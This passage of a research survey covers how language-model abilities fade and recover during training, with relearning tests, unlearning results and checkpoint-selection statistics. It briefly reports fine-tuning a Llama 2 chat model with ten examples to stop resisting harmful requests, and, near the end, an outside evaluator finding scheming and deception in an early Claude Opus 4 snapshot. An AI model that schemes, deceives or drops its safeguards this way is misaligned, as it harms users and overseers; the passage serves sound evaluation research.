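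This difference may help reconcile the results on fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually in their controlled runs, so longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates. Watts and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original study, found that decaying the learning rate only in the last 5% of training reduced forgetting, although decaying it over the last 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss.

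They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights around which the loss stays low. When they fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model trained this way on code, its pretraining loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 after standard training. The benefit grew with the amount of pretraining. They then took a one-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and applied the method for another 50 billion. This reduced forgetting by 31% when they later fine-tuned the model on maths.

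An independent group, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, reproduced the decline in OLMo-1B, but only when they switched abruptly to the fine-tuning data. They also tried a gradual switch:

loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss,

with α rising steadily from 0 to 1. With this method, longer pretraining no longer hurt. On one of the two fine-tuning datasets, the best result came from the final checkpoint. Mixing in some pretraining data throughout fine-tuning also helped.

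In these experiments, longer pretraining therefore made the abilities more vulnerable to later changes but did not remove them. Their loss is a form of catastrophic forgetting rather than an example of a transient capability.

### How common are declines?

Lasting declines are rare on the benchmarks that developers usually report. In *ZGCM-1*, scores rose on every benchmark during pretraining, and the last 1.7 trillion tokens added 2.6 points on MMLU. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) reports overall gains on 12 benchmarks, although scores for programming and advanced maths fluctuated.

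*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports grammar tests of a small GPT-2 model on 67 types of English sentence pair. It highlights one type on which accuracy rose early and then gradually fell. An example is the acceptable "It's herself who Karen criticised" paired with the unacceptable "It's herself who criticised Karen". The model did much worse than chance on these pairs, possibly because the unacceptable sentence has the more common word order.

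| Model | Tests | Declines during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ZGCM-1 | General benchmarks | None from start to finish |
| OLMo-1B, before fine-tuning | General benchmarks | None |
| Apriel-Nemotron 15B | 12 benchmarks | None overall, but some fluctuations |
| Amber 7B | 4 benchmarks | TruthfulQA, and a temporary dip on MMLU |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 67 types of grammar pair | One singled out |
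| Pythia 12B | 12 tests known to be harder for larger models | 8 |

These figures cannot be combined into an overall rate because developers tend to choose benchmarks that reward general progress, while Michaelov and Bergen chose tests on which larger models were already known to do worse. Comparing only the start and end of training can also hide a peak in between.

Declines are much more common at the level of individual predictions. Chang and colleagues followed a million tokens of unseen text through five pretraining runs and found that the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly. Many of these changes were similar across runs, so they were not just noise. Models were more likely to "forget" rare tokens than common ones. Benchmarks can also miss a decline. The MultiBERTs became worse at inferring an unknown word's part of speech, but only a specially designed test revealed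 this.

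## Is a faded capability erased or still recoverable?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether abilities that fade while the training data stay the same are erased or still recoverable. Parts of the old mechanism sometimes survive, but that does not show that the ability can return. Abilities that disappear during fine-tuning can often be recovered for a while, although much longer training can destroy what is left of them.

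### Three tests of what remains

| Test | Sign that something remains | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A different prompt brings the behaviour back | The same prompt, given to a network that never had the ability |
| Inspection | The ability's components, or the information it relied on, are still inside the network | The same search in a network that never had the ability |
| Relearning | The network relearns the ability faster than a network that never had it | A network with otherwise similar training |

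Without these controls, each test can suggest that a capability survived when it didn't. A prompt with worked examples may teach the network the task instead of reviving an old capability. A probe trained on the network's internal vectors may learn the task rather than detect what the network retained. Almost any trained network may learn a new skill faster than an untrained one, because it has useful general features.

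The tests can also disagree without any of them being wrong. If an early layer still computes the right answer but later layers don't use it, a probe will find the answer but every prompt will fail. Relearning can be slow even when the information is intact, because training may have made the old answers so improbable that it takes many steps to make them likely again.

Relearning gives the most useful number, the saving:

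saving = (steps without earlier learning − steps with it) / steps without earlier learning.

If a network that never had an ability needs 1,000 training steps to learn it, and one that lost the ability needs 300, relearning takes 70% fewer steps. Hermann Ebbinghaus studied human memory this way in 1885.

### Abilities that faded on unchanged data

In the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues, in-context learning (ICL) did not return under further ordinary training, although the second-layer heads it had used survived. Its failure to return is weak evidence of erasure, because the training data favour context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), so more training would not bring ICL back even if the network could easily relearn it.

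In the experiment closest to a relearning test, a new network learned ICL quickly when given the original network's final second-layer and output weights. Weights from the middle of the CIWL-only run, which had never had ICL, also helped, so the benefit could come from a shared component rather than from a trace of the lost ability.

Weights from late in the CIWL-only run did not help, so the ICL phase of the ordinary run may have left a trace. However, the two runs also used different data, which could explain the result instead.

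Inspection has found other remnants of faded capabilities. In Prakash and Martin's addition transformer, the attention heads still used the same frequencies after accuracy collapsed. In Turnbull and Simon's kernel account, the general component stays at full strength. The embedding resets of Anand and colleagues prevented an ability from fading, rather than restoring one that had already faded.

No matched relearning test of a naturally faded ability appears to have come out by early December 2026. Fine-tuning studies test recovery more directly, but they are only indirect evidence about natural fading because they examine catastrophic forgetting, which follows a change in training data. A network may lose an ability differently while it is still receiving the data that produced it.

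### A thin wrapper over the old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually adds a small "wrapper" to an ability instead of removing it. They trained transformers to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. If b had been rare in pretraining, accuracy at counting a's fell quickly.

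Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the network's ability to count a's but made it worse at the new task. After fine-tuning, a probe could usually still read the number of a's from the network's internal vectors, although less well when the learning rate was higher.

The researchers then retrained the networks on the original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. The networks counted a perfectly after about 3,000 steps. A control that had first learned to count b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Recovery therefore took about a third fewer steps than the control, a smaller difference than the word "wrapper" might suggest. It took only 100 to 1,000 steps when b had been common in pretraining, but those networks had generally lost less of their ability to count a.

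Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned small models that write short English stories to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. One fine-tuning method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control that had never trained on stories with twists. This makes the two easy to compare:

| Steps of training on twists | Model that had lost the ability | Model that never had it |
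|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The head start is clear after 30 steps and gone by 3,000, so it would not show up in the final score alone. Jain and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues (2023), who separately reached the same conclusion that fine-tuning is unlikely to alter a model's underlying capabilities.

### Facts that survive a change of task

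Zheng, Cai and colleagues (*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, 2025) separated what a model knows from its ability to answer questions about it. They trained a language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about those people. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

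Researchers retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The training half did not contain the answers to the test half, so the model could answer only if it still had the facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% at step 150, and to 96% at the end of training on the new people. The recovered scores were also measured more strictly, since the whole answer had to be right and not only its first token.

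This is strong evidence that the facts survived, but not that the old way of answering did, because the retraining taught question answering again. The result may not apply to the experiments on fading ICL, where the lost ability is a procedure, such as copying a label from the context.

Zheng and colleagues also used ten examples to turn a Llama 2 chat model into an "absolutely obedient" agent. The share of harmful requests it resisted dropped from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought that share back to about 99%. But ten refusals might also be enough to teach refusal to a chat model that never had safety training, so that comparison is needed before this result counts as recovery.

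Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used much closer controls. One of 576 invented facts is that Myrorak's element is zoridium. Zhou gave copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model different histories:

- **Learned:** The model studied the fact itself.
- **Control:** The model saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" equally often, but never together.
- **Wrong:** The model learned a false answer to the same question.

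All the copies then trained on the same stream of new facts. After 100 steps, the models that had learned the fact needed about 0.69 fewer updates to relearn it than the control needed to learn it. A new fact took about 3.7 to 4 updates, so the saving was roughly 18%. Learning a wrong answer gave no clear advantage, which suggests that familiarity with the question was not the main cause of the saving.

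The forgetting in this experiment was only partial. Before relearning began, the models that had learned the fact still favoured the right answer more than those that had not. Their advantage in relearning remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference, but it had almost disappeared after 16 updates. The experiment covered only one model.

### When the three tests disagree

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, applied all three tests to the same transformers. They used an artificial grammar whose rules expand hidden symbols over four levels into a string of 16 visible symbols. They pretrained the transformers on all the rules, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only half of the rules. The transformers soon stopped using the other half.

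| Test | Soon after the deleted rules disappeared | After much longer fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that contains deleted rules | The network understands the prompt but mostly continues with permitted rules | The network often no longer understands the prompt |
| Probe for the hidden symbols | Almost perfect | Information lost |
| Relearning, compared with a new network | Faster for levels 2 to 4, slower for level 1 | Faster only for level 4 |

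Slow relearning does not prove that a capability was erased, as Level 1 shows. Its rules govern neighbouring symbols and are so simple that a new network learns them in very few steps. A fine-tuned network takes longer because it first has to undo the suppression, even though the probe can still detect the information in it. The relearning results come from a single random seed.

Suppression and erasure also depend differently on the learning rate, η. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, changes each weight by roughly η per step. If every step pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If the direction is random, the steps partly cancel and the weight moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second.

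The time to suppression was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time to erasure was proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a third would therefore make suppression take three times as long and erasure nine times as long. Luo and colleagues conclude that a consistent training signal suppresses the behaviour, while accumulated noise slowly destroys the information behind it. Strong weight decay sped up the loss of this information, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it.

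A small model trained on English and French, then only on English, showed a similar pattern. Well before step 100, it had stopped writing French, but it quickly relearned the language from the step-100 checkpoint. Relearning became much slower once the model's internal representations of French had deteriorated. The controls included a model trained only on English and a randomly initialised one.

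If natural fading also has two stages, an ability may be recoverable soon after it declines but unrecoverable later. This remains a conjecture, because ordinary training still includes data on which the old ability would work.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

A model can also have an ability before its score on ordinary prompts rises. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained diffusion models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked them for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs reached almost 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never succeeded.

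The researchers then tried two other methods, changing the internal signal for colour and exaggerating the colour in the prompt, for example by asking for a stronger blue than usual. Both worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, but neither worked much earlier. The interventions alone therefore could not produce the right picture before the network had learned to combine size and colour.

Another experiment tested what was missing at step 6,000 by replacing the prompt-processing component in earlier checkpoints with the one from a successful final model. The modified checkpoints produced small blue circles from ordinary prompts at about the same stage as with the other two methods. The image-making part already worked, but the network had not yet learned to connect the prompt to it.

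In experiments by Park and colleagues, a model trained on photographs of celebrities never learned to generate women with hats from ordinary prompts within two million steps, although changing its internal signals could produce them. A model can therefore have an ability that does not appear on an ordinary test. But these experiments studied abilities that were still emerging, so they do not show that a faded ability returns to this hidden state.

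### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen data from a trained model, shows that models with equally poor scores can be damaged to very different degrees. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues made a 6-billion-parameter model forget a series of texts by raising its loss on them, then retrained it on the same texts. The model's accuracy on these texts was originally 78.9%. The table shows its accuracy after 100 removal requests at each of three learning rates, and the last column shows how far its internal vectors had moved before retraining.

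| Learning rate | After unlearning | After relearning | Internal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 |

Only one of the two models that scored 9.1% and 0.0% accuracy recovered, though both scores look like total failure. The internal shift distinguished the two models before any retraining. Alternative prompts and worked examples did not restore performance after a severe collapse, even when relearning did, so a failed prompt test is poor evidence that a capability has been erased.

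Xu and colleagues retrained the model on the same texts it had forgotten, so some of the recovery could be new learning. In the irreversible case, accuracy on texts the model was supposed to keep also stayed below 2%, so the procedure had ruined the whole model rather than erasing only the targeted texts.

More selective forgetting may be possible. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model that had unlearned facts about five topics then relearned two of them. After 1,000 steps, it answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), models with matched starting scores of about 40% on a test of hazardous knowledge recovered at different speeds. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses models retrained without the unwanted data as the standard for successful forgetting. Tests of natural fading also need this kind of control.

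### An experiment that could settle the question

The two-layer character-labelling network would suit a direct test, because it is small and researchers know which circuits to look for. They could compare how quickly three networks learn ICL from ICL-only data:

1. A checkpoint from the peak of ICL.
2. A checkpoint from long after ICL faded.
3. A control that trained on the ordinary data for as long as the late checkpoint but never had ICL.

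Researchers could make the control by training a network on the ordinary data while preventing its first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, because ICL in this network depends on that attention. They would remove the restriction before the relearning test. All three networks should start the test with a fresh optimiser and use the same learning rate and data.

If T is the number of steps a network takes to reach, say, 90% on the ICL test, then

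retained share = (T_control − T_late) / (T_control − T_peak).

Suppose the peak checkpoint needs 100 steps to reach 90%, the late checkpoint 2,000 and the control 10,000. The retained share is then (10,000 − 2,000)/(10,000 − 100), or 81%. A share near 100% would mean that the late network relearns ICL almost as easily as if the ability had never faded, while a share near 0% would mean that its earlier ability gives it no advantage. If the late checkpoint reaches 90% but the control never does, the length of the control's run gives a lower limit for T_control and therefore for the retained share.

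A low or negative share would need further checking, because the late network might still contain the circuit but have to undo strong suppression first. Probes and transplanted first-layer weights could help test this. Researchers should also train the late network and the control on an unrelated task, in case one of them has become harder to train in general. Repeating the test with several seeds and at several times after the peak would show whether fading begins as suppression and ends as erasure.

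## How should checkpoints be evaluated and chosen when abilities rise and fall?

To keep an ability that fades, a developer has to find the checkpoint where it peaks. Picking the checkpoint with the highest test score is unreliable, because the best of many noisy scores usually overstates the model's ability. It is safer to choose the checkpoint with one set of questions and confirm the choice with another. Both sets need questions that a model can answer only by using that ability.

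### How chance creates a peak

If a model answers n separate questions and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

At 50% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 points either way. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

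If many checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, the best measured score will still be above 50%, and the curve will seem to rise to a peak and fall back. The effect is smaller if the checkpoints' measurement errors are correlated. For example, an easy set of questions raises the whole curve without creating a peak.

| Checkpoints tested | Average best score, independent errors | Average best score, correlation of 0.75 |
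|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 52.8% |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the case where the candidates do differ. The best one's score is too high by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of a candidate's measured lead that is real, and κ depends on the number of candidates (1.87 for 20). If σ is 2.5 points and a fifth of the lead is real, the winner of 20 looks 3.7 points better than it is.

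In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, and choosing checkpoints with only about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on NQ, two collections of factual questions. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and the ranking of nearby checkpoints changed. Even 500 questions per dataset did not guarantee a consistent result, since two evaluations of that size gave the same model overall averages of about 31% and 23%. Verma leaves this conflict unresolved.

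### Separating a decline from noise

Two checkpoints of one model tend to find the same questions hard, so a question-by-question comparison is more sensitive than a comparison of averages. Suppose an early checkpoint answers 250 of 500 questions correctly and the final one answers 230, a drop of four points. If they had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 points, and the drop could easily be chance. But suppose they answered the same questions and disagreed on only 60, with the early checkpoint right on 40 of these and the final one on 20. The standard error is then

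√(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/500) / 500 = 1.5 points.

The drop is now 2.6 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 1% of the time. The 1% figure holds only if the developer chose the two checkpoints before seeing these answers.

Some of the remaining noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers, or several neighbouring checkpoints, reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks. In a paired comparison of single checkpoints, the difference between the runs was 1.7 times its standard error, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5 times. Averaging cannot remove the noise from the choice of questions. Wang points out that even a smooth training curve can hide this noise, because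 every point on the curve usually uses the same questions.

A peak in one training run may also fail to appear in the next. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the random seed moved scores by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. Comparisons within each seed can be steadier. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average scores of a 3-billion-parameter model varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, while the gain from an extra training stage varied by only 0.2. The drop in a fading ability can likewise be measured from peak to end within each run. Averaging the curves first could blur the peak if it comes at different times in different runs.

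Training large models with several seeds takes a lot of compute. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models and found that benchmarks whose scores were noisy across the final checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more between seeds. Researchers can therefore use a single run to estimate how noisy a benchmark is, but not to tell whether a particular peak would recur.

The last safeguard is to test the chosen checkpoint on new questions. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) used half of the test questions to choose the best checkpoint from each of 75 fine-tuning runs. On that half, the chosen checkpoint beat the run's last checkpoint by 1.33 points on average. On the other half, its advantage was 0.05 points, so almost all of the apparent gain came from choosing and testing on the same questions.

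### Smoothing the curve

Nishida and colleagues found that the scores of the LLM-jp models, which were trained on Japanese, English and code, fluctuated more on some tasks than on others. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's training, the standard deviation of its scores was 2.9 points on multiple-choice questions, 0.5 on mathematical reasoning and 0.6 overall.

Combining 2 to 20 neighbouring checkpoints reduced the fluctuations with both methods tested, and larger groups generally reduced them more. Checkpoint averaging takes the mean of each weight and produces a single model. It raised the overall score slightly, from 47.7 to as much as 48.3 out of 100, and lowered the score's standard deviation to about 0.4. An ensemble keeps the checkpoints separate and takes a majority vote on each answer, which works only when there are a few fixed options. It made individual answers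 more stable, but it has to run every checkpoint on every question.

Smoothing can also flatten a real peak. If a model's score is 10 points above its usual level at five neighbouring checkpoints, averaging over 20 checkpoints reduces the peak to 2.5 points.

A better benchmark can reduce the need for smoothing. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the largest gap in scores between comparable models, and its noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its final checkpoints, both divided by the average score. On benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio, small models' results better predicted which training data would work best for a larger model.

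Scoring models by the probability they gave to the right answer, instead of by whether their answer was right, usually raised the ratio. It rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. Scoring by probability could also reveal fading earlier, since the probability of the right answer can fall for a while before the model's answer changes.

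### Why validation loss can select the wrong checkpoint

Many developers keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. If a capability is transient, that checkpoint may come long after its peak, because held-out data from the same source as the training data may not reveal the fading.

In fine-tuning, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can mean stopping too early. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports that validation loss was lowest after the first pass through the data in 10 of 11 runs, but the best task score always came after the third pass or later. This can happen because a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. For example, a model that answers two-choice questions correctly 70% of the time, and always gives its answer a probability of 70%, has an average loss of 0.61. If it later becomes right 80% of the time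 but gives every answer a probability of 99%, its loss rises to 0.93.

In the runs that Chang and colleagues studied, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last one. Choosing by accuracy on validation questions avoided this drop but gave no clear gain over keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing by loss may work better for small classifiers, and Chang and colleagues cite *Don't stop me now* (2026) in support of this.

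### Building a test that only one strategy can pass

Models with similar scores on ordinary examples can rely on different strategies. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of the language model BERT that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but the two sentences share most of their words. Copies that relied on shared words did well on ordinary pairs but got pairs like this one wrong.

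A developer can build a test for a particular strategy in four steps:

1. **Make the strategies disagree.** Write down the answer that each strategy would give, and keep only the questions where the answers differ. Singh and colleagues did this by giving familiar characters random new labels.
2. **Use fresh material.** Invented names and newly generated rules cannot be in the training data.
3. **Check the test on control networks.** A network trained on data that require the wanted strategy should pass. One that cannot use this strategy should score at chance.
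4. **Add control questions.** These have the same format, but either strategy can solve them. If scores on these fall too, the model may be struggling with the format.

### How often to test

Suppose an ability stays near its peak for w training steps and the developer tests every d steps. If d is larger than w, the chance that a test falls within the peak is w/d. For a peak of 5,000 steps and tests every 20,000, this is 25%. To guarantee k tests within the peak, the developer needs to test at least every w/k steps, so getting five tests within this 5,000-step peak requires testing every 1,000 steps.

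The spacing between tests also affects the measured height of a peak. Suppose the score rises and falls in equally steep straight lines over a total of w steps, and the model is tested every d steps. Some test will fall within d/2 steps of the top, so the highest measured score misses at most d/w of the peak's height. For example, testing every 1,000 steps captures at least 80% of the height of a 5,000-step peak.

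Developers rarely know in advance when a peak will come or how long it will last. In Carroll and colleagues' regression networks, the peak came more than five times as late with 128 training tasks as with 16. One solution is to lengthen the interval between tests by a constant factor. If each test comes at 1.41 times the step number of the previous one, any peak that lasts from some step to twice that step contains at least two tests, and about 22 tests cover steps 100 to 145,000. Evenly spaced tests would have to run every 50 steps to catch the earliest of these peaks twice, which means about 2,900 tests. The intervals between LLM-jp checkpoints grow similarly at first, from 1 step to 1,000, and then stay at 1,000.

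Another solution is to save many checkpoints, test a few, and then test more near the promising ones. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how a Microsoft team does this for a model that suggests code changes. The team tests a checkpoint every 100 steps on 19 selected cases, then about every 10 steps around the promising ones. The best candidates go on to four larger benchmarks, trials by people, and finally experiments with users.

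Nineteen cases are very few. If they were a random sample, a 50% pass rate would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Testing more checkpoints around high scores also makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. The later stages can catch a bad checkpoint that passed by luck, but a good one that failed the 19-case test may never reach them.

### Stop early, keep several, average or continue?

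The best choice depends on how often users will need the fading ability. Suppose an early checkpoint uses the general rule from the opening example (right 90% of the time) and the final one uses the memorised answers (right on 99% of familiar questions and 50% of new ones). The final checkpoint is better overall only if fewer than about 18% of the questions are new. If 30% are new, the early checkpoint scores 90% and the final one 84.3%. A system that used the final checkpoint for familiar questions and the early one for new questions would score 96.3%.

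| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early | New tasks are common | Loses what later training would have added |
| Keep several checkpoints | The system can tell which one suits a question | More storage, and mistakes in choosing |
| Average neighbouring checkpoints | They use the same strategy and differ mainly by noise | Unlikely to restore an ability that all of them have lost |
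| Continue training | Later gains matter more than the fading ability | Loses the ability |

Stopping training early is easiest to justify when one change matters more than the rest, such as an image generator starting to copy its training data. It is harder to justify for a general language model, because its abilities may peak at different times.

Averaging checkpoints takes little compute because it needs no further training. *MaP* (2025) explains its benefit by treating each checkpoint as an ideal set of weights plus random noise. If the noise is independent across checkpoints, averaging N of them divides its variance by N. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six pretraining checkpoints of a language model and reports that such averages were consistently better than any single checkpoint in the group. But *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German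 and English* (2026) reports no decisive gain in tests of 22 averaged models.

The A.X K2 checkpoints spanned only about 8 billion tokens. Over longer stretches, the ideal weights also change, so an average includes outdated ones. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) gives this as a reason to average only recent checkpoints. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) cites an earlier study in which widely spaced checkpoints often combined badly, but itself found that wider spacing sometimes helped.

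### When averaging mixes incompatible solutions

Two good sets of weights can have a bad average. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is (w² − 1)². Both w = −1 and w = 1 have a loss of 0, but their average, w = 0, has a loss of 1.

Juneja and colleagues found such barriers between real models. When they mixed the weights of a BERT copy that relied on shared words with those of one that used grammar, the result often had a higher loss on ordinary sentences than either original. This rise was usually absent when both copies used the same strategy. The copies came from separate fine-tuning runs, so the result is only indirect evidence about checkpoints from one run.

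The risk is plausible within a run if the network changes its strategy. In the two-layer character-labelling network, for example, first-layer heads attended to the previous token at the peak of in-context learning and to their own token later. An average of the two might do neither job well. Before using an average, a developer can test several mixtures,

weights = α × checkpoint A + (1 − α) × checkpoint B,

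with α between 0 and 1. A rise in loss at intermediate values suggests that the checkpoints are incompatible. The developer should also run the strategy-specific test, because the loss can stay low while the mixture loses the wanted ability.

### Testing snapshots for safety

Developers often run safety tests on a checkpoint saved before training ends. Later training can weaken a safeguard that the checkpoint had, or remove a dangerous ability that earlier checkpoints still have. A test of one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the others.

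Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much scheming and deception in an early snapshot that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic attributed the problem largely to the snapshot's excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions, which later training mostly corrected. Anthropic tested several snapshots, as well as the release candidates, for dangerous capabilities, and different snapshots did best in different areas of risk.

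Safety frameworks tend to focus on growing capabilities. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then in force required a full assessment of models that were notably more capable than the last one assessed, which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Such a rule could miss a safeguard that weakens while the model's capabilities stay about the same.

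A more complete plan would test the version users will get and also the checkpoint where each dangerous ability was strongest, because a faded ability may be easy to restore. Developers should also repeat the tests after fine-tuning, which can damage a model more when it has been pretrained for longer.

Comparing checkpoints requires the same care as looking for a peak. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives two versions of a model the same questions and compares their answers in pairs. The method also includes a comparison of two samples of answers from a single model, where any difference must be noise, and a check that it can detect changes known to be real. The error calculation groups paraphrases of the same question, since a model that fails one is likely to fail the others.
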